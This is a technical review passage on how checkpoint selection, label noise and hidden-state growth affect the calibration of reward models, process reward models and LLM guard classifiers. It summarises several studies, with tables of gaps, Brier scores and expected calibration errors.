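If loss and accuracy reach their best values at different epochs, choosing a checkpoint by loss should sacrifice some accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Don't stop me now*. They varied the training loss, the validation criterion for choosing a checkpoint, and the metric for judging the chosen checkpoint. The metrics were accuracy, macro-F1 (which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones) and the Matthews correlation coefficient. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test result fell below the best test result at any epoch, as a share of that best result. If the best checkpoint gets 80% right and the chosen one 72%, the gap is 0.10.

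Most runs used small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular data sets of 1,000 to about 45,000 examples each. The networks had 0.3 to 50 times as many parameters as training examples and were trained for up to 20,000 epochs. The other runs trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

In the first setting, training ran to the end and the validation criterion was used to choose a checkpoint from the whole run. In the second, the criterion was also used to stop training after 20 epochs without improvement. The table gives the 95th percentiles of the gaps in accuracy for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

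| Validation criterion | Images, full run | Images, early stopping | Tabular, full run | Tabular, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| PolyLoss | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.171 |
| C-Loss | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.193 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.104 | 0.198 |

On images, choosing checkpoints by cross-entropy left a gap of 0.183, which means that a network that could have classified 60% of the test images correctly would get only 49% right. Choosing by accuracy nearly removed the gap, and so did choosing by C-Loss, a loss that limits the penalty for any one mistake. Cross-entropy is 2.3 when the true class gets a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 when it gets 0.001. For the same probabilities, C-Loss is 0.80 and 0.86 with the study's settings and a target of 1. A few very confident mistakes can therefore greatly raise a checkpoint's cross-entropy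 while hardly affecting its C-Loss, which probably explains why choosing by C-Loss led to nearly the same image checkpoints as choosing by accuracy.

Choosing by accuracy did much worse on tabular data when accuracy also decided when to stop. The change was even larger for macro-F1, which had the smallest gap of the four criteria over full runs (0.171) and the largest with early stopping (0.434). Small validation sets are a likely reason. The smallest data sets leave about 135 validation examples, so accuracy moves in steps of 0.7 percentage points and can easily stay flat for 20 epochs. The stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement, so training then ends. A loss is less likely to stay flat because it changes a little at every epoch.

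Apicella and colleagues did not measure calibration. They list ECE, transformers (the type of network behind language models) and language tasks among the things their study leaves out. They also did not test calibration-aware criteria, such as the previous section's rule of choosing the lowest loss after temperature scaling. The study therefore measures the downside of choosing by loss but not the benefit. Its most useful lesson for reward models is to separate the decision about when to stop training from the decision about which checkpoint to use. Fine-tuning runs are short, so a developer can usually finish the run, keep every checkpoint and choose afterwards.

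Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss seems to reduce accuracy less when the model is a pretrained language model. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems and partly on commonsense questions. Over 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a test accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

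On 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 to roughly 300 examples improved checkpoint selection by loss by only 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It improved selection by the accuracy of generated answers by 0.32 points. Noise was therefore probably not the only problem with selecting by loss. But selecting by generated accuracy didn't clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint either (the difference was 0.01 points). The loss in these runs is averaged over every token of a written solution, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether the final answer is right. For a guard model that writes a one-word verdict, the loss is much closer to what the model is judged on.

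### A medical classifier, checkpoint by checkpoint

*TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) reports the ECE of two checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run. Its models read a description of a patient and a clinical trial, and give the probability that the patient is eligible. They are built similarly to reward models and guard models. One version adds a scoring layer that compares the network's internal states for the two possible answers. The other, called the control, uses the logits of the tokens "A" and "B", much as a guard model's score comes from "safe" and "unsafe".

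They fine-tuned Qwen language models of 0.8, 9 and 27 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They trained on 9,302 patient-trial pairs for three epochs (1,746 steps) and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

For the models with 9 billion parameters or more, the development loss usually reached its minimum at step 400, about 0.7 epochs in. It then rose while development accuracy stayed about the same. Two of the control runs had their minimum at step 200, and these also had the lowest test accuracy of the larger control models. To check whether the rule had stopped them too early, Ibrahim and colleagues went back and tested the step-400 checkpoints too:

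| | Step 200 (chosen) | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model, accuracy | 75.18% | 75.48% |
| 9B model, Brier score | 0.172 | 0.186 |
| 9B model, ECE | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| 27B model, accuracy | 78.25% | 78.11% |
| 27B model, Brier score | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| 27B model, ECE | 0.028 | 0.039 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In the 9B run, another 200 steps tripled the ECE but did not change accuracy, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either checkpoint. In the 27B run, the same number of steps harmed calibration much less.

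This evidence is weak. It covers two runs, which Ibrahim and colleagues picked because their results were poor, and the ECE figures for the two checkpoints have no confidence intervals. The comparison also omits the loss after temperature scaling, so we can't tell whether the 9B model had only become overconfident, which a single temperature would correct, or had also got worse at separating eligible patients from ineligible ones.

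By the argument in the previous section, overconfidence should grow mainly from the second epoch on, because every example in the first epoch is new. Here the loss began to rise before the first epoch was over. Although no pair had been repeated, the 9,302 training pairs come from just 60 invented patients, so by step 200 the network had already processed each patient's description about 50 times. It could therefore learn things about those patients that don't carry over to anyone else. Preference data can have the same problem when many pairs share a prompt.

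Selection by loss failed in a different way for the smallest models. When Ibrahim and colleagues started a 0.8B model with fresh additions, the rule chose checkpoints with a development loss between 0.67 and 0.72, close to the 0.69 that a model gets by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. The chosen models were right on 53% to 55% of the test set, while answering "eligible" every time would have been right on 56%. In some runs, development accuracy later rose to between 65% and 67%.

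Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss can select the useless one over a later, more accurate one. Suppose the later checkpoint is right on 66% of pairs and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80. Its loss is 0.69, the same as that of a coin flip. Temperature scaling would lower the probability to 0.66 and the loss to 0.64, so a rule that compared losses after scaling would select the later checkpoint. Ibrahim and colleagues kept to the rule they had fixed in advance and did not run the later 0.8B checkpoints on the test set, so the 65% to 67% comes only from development data.

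The development set also gave imprecise estimates of accuracy, because its 2,233 pairs came from only 15 patients. If the pairs were independent, an accuracy of 78% would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. But accuracy varied between patients, with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points on the test set, which implies a standard error closer to 3 points for 15 patients. The development loss was noisy too, moving between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint in one 9B run.

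A development set of only 15 patients can also make a correction applied after training unreliable. Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a temperature and an adjustment for class frequency on the development set, then applied both to the test scores. The accuracy of one 27B control fell from 81.25% to 79.54%, while that of another rose from 78.25% to 79.23%. Unlike a temperature, the class-frequency adjustment can move cases across the 0.5 cut-off, and the development set was too small to determine how far to move them.

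The models with the new scoring layer had almost the same accuracy as the controls but were worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063 against 0.024 at 9B and 0.089 against 0.028 at 27B. They were mostly underconfident. The 9B model was right more often than its probabilities implied in every bin, and the 27B model in every bin but the highest. So fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model overconfident, particularly when the developer stops it early. It is unclear why the two designs differ. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a new layer makes training harder without adding information, because a language model already represents the two answers in its output layer. They didn't test this, and the two designs also used different prompts.

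### One epoch or several for reward models

Repeated material is a bigger problem for reward models, because the same answer can appear in many training pairs. In 2022, OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human preferences. Nine answers give 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same batch fixed this, because the model then learned from each answer in one update instead of eight. OpenAI still trained for only one epoch, because further epochs made the validation loss clearly worse.

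The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of how often a reward model has trained on the same text. If every pair has its own prompt and two answers that appear nowhere else, the model trains on each of them once per epoch. In a data set with 36 shuffled pairs per prompt, the model trains on each prompt dozens of times per epoch.

OpenAI stopped training because validation loss was rising, which overconfidence alone can cause. The advice on when to stop can change if models are judged by accuracy instead. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models while building the benchmark *RewardBench 2*, and found that more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice. In most of the benchmark, a reward model scores four answers and must score the one correct answer highest. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other subjects.

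These findings are compatible, because a second epoch can raise the validation loss and still improve the ranking, as happened with the CIFAR-100 network in 2017. They don't cleanly demonstrate that pattern, though, because the models, the data and the test questions all differed. Malik and colleagues tested on prompts from outside the training data, where the best training length may differ from that for held-out pairs from the same source as the training data.

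One part of RewardBench 2 comes closer to measuring calibration. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct ones. Malik and colleagues describe this as testing whether a model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. But tripling every score triples both gaps and leaves the result the same. So although the test can detect a model that arbitrarily scores some correct answers above others, it can't detect one whose probabilities are all too extreme. A second epoch that tripled every margin wouldn't lower the model's score on any part of the benchmark.

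A developer can also train for longer by adding new pairs instead of repeating old ones. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of four public preference data sets. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose with more data, most of all on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, where each doubling added between 2.4% and 4.7% on average. On the first version of RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better on its safety questions than models trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a general set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

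None of these results establishes whether a reward model's calibration gets better or worse in a second epoch. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, and validation loss depends on both calibration and ranking. A developer could find out with little extra computation by recording the validation loss at each checkpoint before and after temperature scaling.

### Flipping the labels

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the result. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their calibration improved. For a 7B Llama 2 chat model trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons, ECE fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086.

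The Bradley-Terry loss explains most of why noisier labels gave better probabilities. If a share p of people prefer answer A, then after 30% of the labels have flipped, A wins in a share 0.3 + 0.4p of the training pairs. Even when everyone prefers A, it wins only 70% of the time, so a model that fits these rates gives A a probability of at most 0.70, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. The measured probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased. This shift improves the calibration of a model that starts out overconfident, as would anything else that pulled its probabilities towards 0.5.

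Training on flipped labels can lower a reward model's ECE while making it less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model trained on clean labels gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 in every pair and is right on 77% of them, so its ECE is 0.18. Training on flipped labels lowers the probability to 0.70 and the accuracy to 72%. The ECE falls to 0.02, but the refinement error rises from 0.54 to 0.59. Dividing the clean model's margins by 2.4 would have brought its ECE to zero without reducing its accuracy.

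Information theory leads to the same conclusion. A clean label on an evenly matched pair carries one bit of information. If 30% of labels are wrong and nobody knows which, each label carries at most 0.12 bits. At 50%, the labels carry no information, and training on them produces the useless model described earlier, which gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and has an ECE of zero.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to other settings either. These ECEs come from RewardBench examples rather than held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so the original 0.183 includes whatever error came from moving to a different kind of question. A model tested on pairs like those it learned from might start with a smaller error, and the same flipping could then make it underconfident.

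Models trained on HH-RLHF and on comparisons from the LMSYS chatbot arena collapsed towards 0.5 faster than those trained on the other data sets. Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since flipping labels leaves less to learn from pairs on which people already disagreed more. A pair on which 95% of people agree still has a winning rate of 68% after the flips, while one on which 75% agree drops to 60%.

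Label smoothing, which lowers the target probabilities below 1, should give some of the benefit of flipping labels without the damage. Keeping the original labels and setting every target to 0.7 gives the same loss, on average, as flipping 30% of the labels, and a margin of 0.85 minimises the loss in both cases. But a network large enough to memorise its training pairs can memorise the wrong answers in flipped labels. Label smoothing avoids this because it never reverses a preference.

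Smoothing gives the same target of 0.7 to a pair on which everyone agrees and to one that splits people almost evenly. The soft labels described in the previous section, which average the verdicts of several annotators, would give those pairs targets near 1 and 0.5. This adds information that a single verdict lacks, so by this reasoning soft labels should lower ECE without lowering accuracy. The flipping experiment can't confirm that, because it lowers the model's confidence by removing information.

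### Where the growing scores come from

The theory in the previous section traced overconfidence to logits that keep growing after the classifier has learned its training examples. In the image network that Soudry and colleagues studied, the weights of the last layer doubled in size. Reward models seem to grow in a different place. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, split the score into three factors:

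score = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ.

Here w is the weight vector of the scoring layer, h is the network's final hidden state for a prompt and answer, ψ is the angle between them, and the bars denote length. Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and found that ‖w‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers grew. In the 3B models, the average and spread of this distance both increased during training, and its tail of very large values lengthened.

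The proposed explanation is that the scoring layer never gets a large update. Each training pair changes the layer's weights w by an amount proportional to σ(−margin) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖. At the start of training, the change is small because a language model gives the two answers similar hidden states. By the time the states have moved apart, the margin is large, so σ(−margin) is small. Most of the growth in the margins therefore comes from changes in the rest of the network. A developer who wants to slow that growth can't rely on a penalty on the scoring layer's weights, because those weights hardly change.

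Hong and colleagues add a different penalty, the square of the average score over all the answers in a batch. They report that this made the lengths of the hidden states vary much less, and that the lengths stayed in a similar range on prompts and answers unlike the training data. Their explanation is less convincing, because they say that the penalty holds back extreme scores, but as defined it depends only on the average. For example, if a batch has two pairs of answers, one scored 3 and −3 and the other 10 and −10, the average is zero and there is no penalty, although the margins are 6 and 20. The gradient they give is proportional to each answer's own score, which is the gradient of a penalty on the squared scores instead. These problems don't change the measured effect on the hidden states, but nothing in the penalty forces the margins towards the right size.

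A test of the penalty used 51,200 training pairs, with an existing reward model supplying the "true" preferences. The penalty gave the best agreement with those preferences in all four settings, including prompts and answer-writing models absent from training. Adding a loss term that pushes chosen and rejected scores further apart lowered accuracy, which fits the view that excessive growth is harmful.

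Limiting the margins too strictly also made results worse. One alternative divided each margin by the square root of the sum of the two squared scores. That ratio can't exceed 1.41, so no answer could get a probability above 0.80 during training. This version did worse than the ordinary loss in every setting. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information about quality and that developers should restrain it gently.

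On RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its comparisons by difficulty, the gains for an 8B model were uneven. With the strongest penalty, the model got 55.7% of the hard comparisons right, against 47.8% for a published model trained on the same preference data, but 81.9% of the easy ones, against 88.4%. The two models' overall scores were almost equal, at 70.0% and 70.1%, so they differed mainly in which comparisons they got right.

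*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) works on the same part of the network with a different method. It retains the language model's original word-predicting layer alongside the scoring layer and keeps training it on text, so the hidden states have to stay useful for generating text as well as scoring it.

Hong and colleagues connect the growth of hidden states to overconfidence by analogy with ordinary classifiers, and these comparisons measure accuracy and rank agreement. Growth alone doesn't make a model overconfident. Margins start near zero and should widen while the model is learning to tell good answers from bad ones. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly should have larger margins than one that ranks 60% correctly. The warning sign of overconfidence is an average margin on validation pairs that keeps rising after accuracy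 on those pairs has levelled off.

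## Measured calibration of finished reward models

In 2022, the AI company Anthropic trained reward models on comparisons by crowdworkers, who chatted with a language model and picked one of two answers at each turn. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) held back 35% of the data and plotted how often the higher-scoring answer won at each score margin. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, with points very close to the sigmoid curve. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning the higher-scoring answer won a little more often than the margin implied. Anthropic typically trained these models for one epoch, which fits the earlier argument that overconfidence grows mainly from the second epoch on.

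Anthropic planned to use the scores as rewards, so the size of the difference between two scores mattered. Bai and colleagues trusted the scores to predict how often people would prefer a policy's answers, but only within the range of scores they had tested and for prompts and answers like those in training. Reinforcement learning later pushed scores far above that range, and the reward models became unreliable there.

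A curve that pools all pairs can hide problems even within the range. The models picked the preferred answer less often when both answers had high scores. This is partly expected, because two good answers tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should often be wrong when the margin is small. But Bai and colleagues also suggest that excellent answers are harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data. A margin of 2 between two excellent answers may therefore be less reliable than the same margin between two mediocre ones.

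The probabilities also apply only to clear preferences, because Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker marked their preference as the weakest strength. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Sixty have a clear preference and split 48 to 12, and the other 40 hardly care and split evenly. A model trained and tested on only the clear preferences should give the more popular answer a probability of 80%, although only 68 of the 100 people picked it.

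### Selecting models for calibration

*RewardUQ* covers a much wider range of models. Each of its reward models gives an answer a score and a range of plausible scores around it. If answer A scores 2 ± 0.5 and answer B scores 1 ± 0.4, the margin is between 0.1 and 1.9, so the probability that people prefer A is between 0.52 and 0.87, with a best estimate of 0.73. The study compares four ways of getting such a range:

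| Method | Trained parts | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 two-layer networks on top of a frozen language model | Spread of the 20 scores |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Eight sets of small additions to the language model | Spread of the eight scores |
| Dropout | The language model itself, which scores an answer by how much more likely the answer became in training | Spread over 20 runs with random parts of the final state switched off |
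| Bayesian linear layer | One scoring layer on a frozen language model | Uncertainty about the layer's weights, given the training pairs |

The base models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models also come from the Qwen3 family but had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods need more computation, so the study used them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork set (77,000) and the Tulu 3 set (273,000). Every run lasted one epoch.

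To choose the learning rate and other settings, the researchers tested each combination on about 1,000 UltraFeedback validation pairs. They discarded any combination with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.05, or with an error above 0.01 in the probability ranges, then picked the best of the rest using a score that combines accuracy and confidence. On RewardBench, the chosen models mostly had an ECE below 0.10 and an error in the ranges below 0.04.

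This procedure makes calibration part of model selection, and developers could easily copy it. But they can't use the RewardBench results to predict the calibration of a reward model chosen for accuracy alone. Selecting for calibration may partly explain why these errors are smaller than the 0.183 that Shen and colleagues measured on RewardBench for a Llama 2 reward model, also trained on UltraFeedback, though the base models and training methods differed too.

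The cut-off of 0.05 isn't far above the noise. If 1,000 pairs are spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.03 from sampling noise alone. The test of the ranges is lenient because it counts an error only when the observed rate falls outside the range, so a model that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would have no errors.

*RewardUQ* makes two statements about model size that seem to conflict. In its reliability diagrams, the 0.6-billion-parameter models gave more probabilities near 0.5 than the 4-billion ones, and were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme probabilities. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the smaller gains from larger models to their greater overconfidence. Part of the conflict comes from the word "confident", which refers to a probability far from 0.5 in the diagrams, but in the selection score means that the ranges around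 the two answers' scores don't overlap.

The evidence that larger models are more overconfident is weak. Confident mistakes became rarer as models grew, although confident correct choices increased faster. The selection score also penalises the same number of confident mistakes more heavily when the model is more accurate, because it divides their share by (1 − w) + 0.2w, where w is the accuracy. If 5% of pairs are confident mistakes, the penalty is 0.11 at 70% accuracy and 0.18 at 90%. The gains could therefore shrink without any increase in overconfidence. However, the error in the ranges rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which points to a problem at large sizes.

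### Ratings of single answers

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a low ECE of 5.18% on RewardBench, but for a different kind of probability. Its reward model rates one answer at a time from 1 to 9, and the probabilities of the nine digit tokens form a distribution over ratings. Training raises the probability that the chosen answer's rating is higher than the rejected one's. Another version is also trained on answers labeled bad, normal or good, so that it puts its probability on ratings 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, respectively.

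The ECE calculation pools the ratings into the same three tiers and compares them with tier labels that GPT-4o and people verified. It tests whether answers the model rates as good are good as often as its probabilities imply, not whether people prefer one answer to another.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on preferences | 81.04% | 10.62% |
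| Trained on preferences and tier labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The accuracy here also seems to refer to tiers. On ordinary RewardBench pairs, the version with tier labels scored 88.9%, slightly below the 91.3% scored by the version without them.

The 26.72% figure comes from a language model with no reward training, so the fall to 5.18% doesn't show an advantage over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It does show that fine-tuning can improve calibration when the starting model is bad at the task. The test may also favour the version with tier labels, because GPT-4o supplied most of its training labels for general questions too.

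Much of the improvement may come from higher accuracy. If the models are overconfident throughout and the ECE uses the probability of the most likely tier, the average confidence is the accuracy plus the ECE. That gives 96% for the untrained model, 92% for the one trained on preferences and 96% for the one with tier labels. The last model would be as confident as the untrained one, but right much more often.

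### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

In use, all these models face inputs that differ from their training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tests the effect of such differences by changing the prompts, the answers or both, for example by translating them. Calibration was already poor before any change, with an accuracy of 72.3% and an ECE of 14.53%. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so if all the calibration errors were in the same direction, the average confidence could have been either about 87% or about 58%.

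A shift to unfamiliar data can lower both a model's ECE and its accuracy. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72% on familiar pairs, and that in another language its confidence drops to 65% and its accuracy to 60%. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05. Studies of distribution shift therefore need to report accuracy and average confidence along with ECE.

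A low average error can also hide a few serious ones. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model got 86% of them right but was confidently wrong on three. In each of the three, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was a polished explanation with misleading details. The worst error was on a question about how US presidential elections work, where the model strongly preferred an explanation with errors to an answer that suggested a web search. This may have happened because people had written both answers, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

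A reward model sometimes stays calibrated when the answers it scores change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge once, on answers from four language models, and then used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed slightly below the true share of correct answers, by 0.04 to 0.06. Errors can cancel out in an average, but the judge's probabilities also followed the true accuracy about twice as closely as those of a comparison judge. This was a fairly mild test because the run was short and every question had a known answer.

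### Scores for reasoning steps

Process reward models score unfinished solutions, usually after each reasoning step. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) treats the score as the probability that a given language model will reach the correct final answer if it continues from that point. Leading process reward models often overestimated this probability.

The true probability depends on which language model continues the solution. A strong model might finish a half-solved problem correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, so no single score can be calibrated for both. A process reward model can become miscalibrated when the developer changes the language model, even if the problems and steps stay the same.

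Overestimates matter if the developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate, as *Know What You Don't Know* proposes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct solution. If the real chance is 20%, five attempts give only a 67% chance.

Researchers estimate the true probability by having the language model finish the solution many times. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses 16 attempts per sample. At a true probability of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. At a true probability of 2%, all 16 attempts fail 72% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) lists this noise among its limitations, especially for success rates near zero.

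Simple corrections seem to help reward models less than they helped image classifiers. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* tested three on a held-out fifth of the data: temperature scaling, isotonic regression (fitting a curve that never decreases) and histogram binning (replacing every score in a bin with the observed success rate for that bin). All three had a limited effect, and on most measures they did worse than the paper's own Bayesian method and a method that predicts quantiles of the success rate. This is probably because they use only the score, so they can't distinguish an easy step from a hard one with the same score.

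*Distributional Process Reward Models* instead bases its correction on the network's internal states, which contain more information than the score. This generally improved calibration on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME. The correction still couldn't produce useful probabilities when the original model ranked solutions badly.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from these studies that the ordinal model, at 5.18%, is better calibrated than the others. The studies measured different things:

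| Source | Meaning of the probability | Source of truth | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker prefers this answer | Crowdworkers' verdicts | Shown as a curve |
| *RewardUQ* | This answer is the better of two | The answer that RewardBench marks as better | Mostly below 10% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | This answer is bad, normal or good | Tier labels verified by GPT-4o and people | 5.18% |
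| *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* | The model has picked the preferred answer | Preference labels on unseen pairs | 14.53% |

The difficulty of the test pairs alone can change the ECE a lot. A model's confidence can't exceed 100%, so if a model is right on 90% of pairs, overconfidence can raise its ECE to 10% at most. At 72% accuracy, the limit is 28%. An ECE of 8% might therefore mean severe overconfidence on an easy benchmark but mild overconfidence on a hard one.

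Measured calibration also depends on how confidence is defined. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, the ordinal model allows ties. If it spreads its probability evenly over the nine ratings for each of two answers, each answer beats the other with a probability of 0.44, and they tie with a probability of 0.11. Some papers don't measure preference probabilities. *InfAlign* (2024), for example, calls a reward model miscalibrated when its scores don't match an answer's rank among other answers to the same prompt.

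A fair comparison would need every model to score the same pairs, with the same labels, bins and definition of confidence.

### What counts as the truth

Even with a shared test set, the researchers would have to decide what the probabilities should match. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. If every pair of responses divided people in the same proportion, that proportion would be about 75 to 25. A perfect reward model could then predict one person's choice only about 75% of the time, and its calibrated probability for the more popular response in every pair would be about 0.75.

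In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference pair typically has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. They treat each verdict as a random draw from the population. To estimate the underlying preference rates, they used histogram binning to recalibrate open reward models for several public data sets. Most rates in the PKU safety data were close to 50%, while most pairs in the Skywork data had a clear favourite.

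These estimates may overstate how much people disagree, because the recalibrated score is an average over all the pairs in a bin. If 100 pairs have a score of 0.7, it could be that 70% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pair, or that everyone prefers it in 70 pairs and everyone prefers the other answer in the remaining 30. With one verdict per pair, the model looks equally well calibrated in both cases. Asking two people about each pair would distinguish the cases, because the two people would agree 58% of the time in the first and always in the second. A rate near 50% in the PKU data could therefore mean that people disagree or that the reward model can't predict which answer they prefer.

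Careless labels, like flipped labels, pull observed preference rates towards 50%. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the others. If 90% of careful people prefer an answer and annotators are careful 80% of the time, the answer wins 82% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that gives it a probability of 0.82 is calibrated to the labels but underconfident about careful judgements. Developers can't use a good ECE on such data to decide whether the policy should satisfy the recorded preferences or the careful ones.

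Who the annotators are also matters, because a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly may be wrong about other people's. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data.

Ordinal ratings could represent some disagreement, for example by putting half the probability on a rating of 2 and half on 8. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* counts only disagreement about how much better the chosen answer is. It leaves out disagreement about which answer is better, which a preference probability is supposed to measure.

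Majority voting hides disagreement among annotators. If 70% of people prefer an answer, it will win a vote among five random annotators 84% of the time. A model that correctly gives that answer a probability of 0.70 will therefore look underconfident by 14 percentage points when the test labels are majority votes.

A benchmark with one correct answer per pair goes further, because it doesn't allow for legitimate disagreement. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.75 to the higher-scoring answer in every pair, and 75% of people prefer that answer. If the benchmark marks the same answer as correct in 95% of the pairs, the model has an ECE of 0.20. A developer could remove this error with a temperature of 0.37, which makes every margin 2.7 times larger. The model would then give a probability of 0.95 to answers that only 75% of people prefer.

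The benchmark's labels are usually the right standard for calibration in mathematics or code, where answers can be checked, while the rate at which people prefer one response over another makes more sense for advice, style or humour. RewardBench averages chat, safety and reasoning questions together, so a low ECE on it doesn't establish that a reward model is calibrated to either standard.

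## Measured calibration of finished safety classifiers

Audits of safety classifiers also depend on which labels count as correct, but these labels follow a safety policy instead of people's preferences. Two operators can disagree about whether a request for lock-picking advice is unsafe, and a guard model calibrated to one operator's labels will be miscalibrated on the other's. Labels also differ between public benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own labeling rules.

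### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine open guard models. All nine can judge answers, and six can also judge prompts. Of the twelve benchmarks, seven contain prompts, four contain answers, and one contains attack prompts with the answers they produced. Liu and colleagues computed confidences with the verdict-token formula given earlier and ECE with the usual 15 bins. They left out commercial moderation services because those services' scores can't easily be interpreted as probabilities.

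The table gives each guard's average ECE in percent, with its lowest and highest benchmark results in brackets. It excludes the attack prompts.

| Guard | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 (9.0 to 68.1) | 22.7 (14.2 to 29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 (12.2 to 34.7) | 23.2 (12.8 to 29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 (7.6 to 33.4) | 24.0 (11.1 to 32.3) |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 (8.0 to 50.5) | 26.1 (18.1 to 30.9) |
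| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 (8.2 to 59.4) | 19.4 (15.2 to 25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4 to 33.8) | 18.8 (12.8 to 23.3) |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | 28.0 (15.1 to 52.5) |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | 17.8 (13.1 to 25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 (7.7 to 17.7) |

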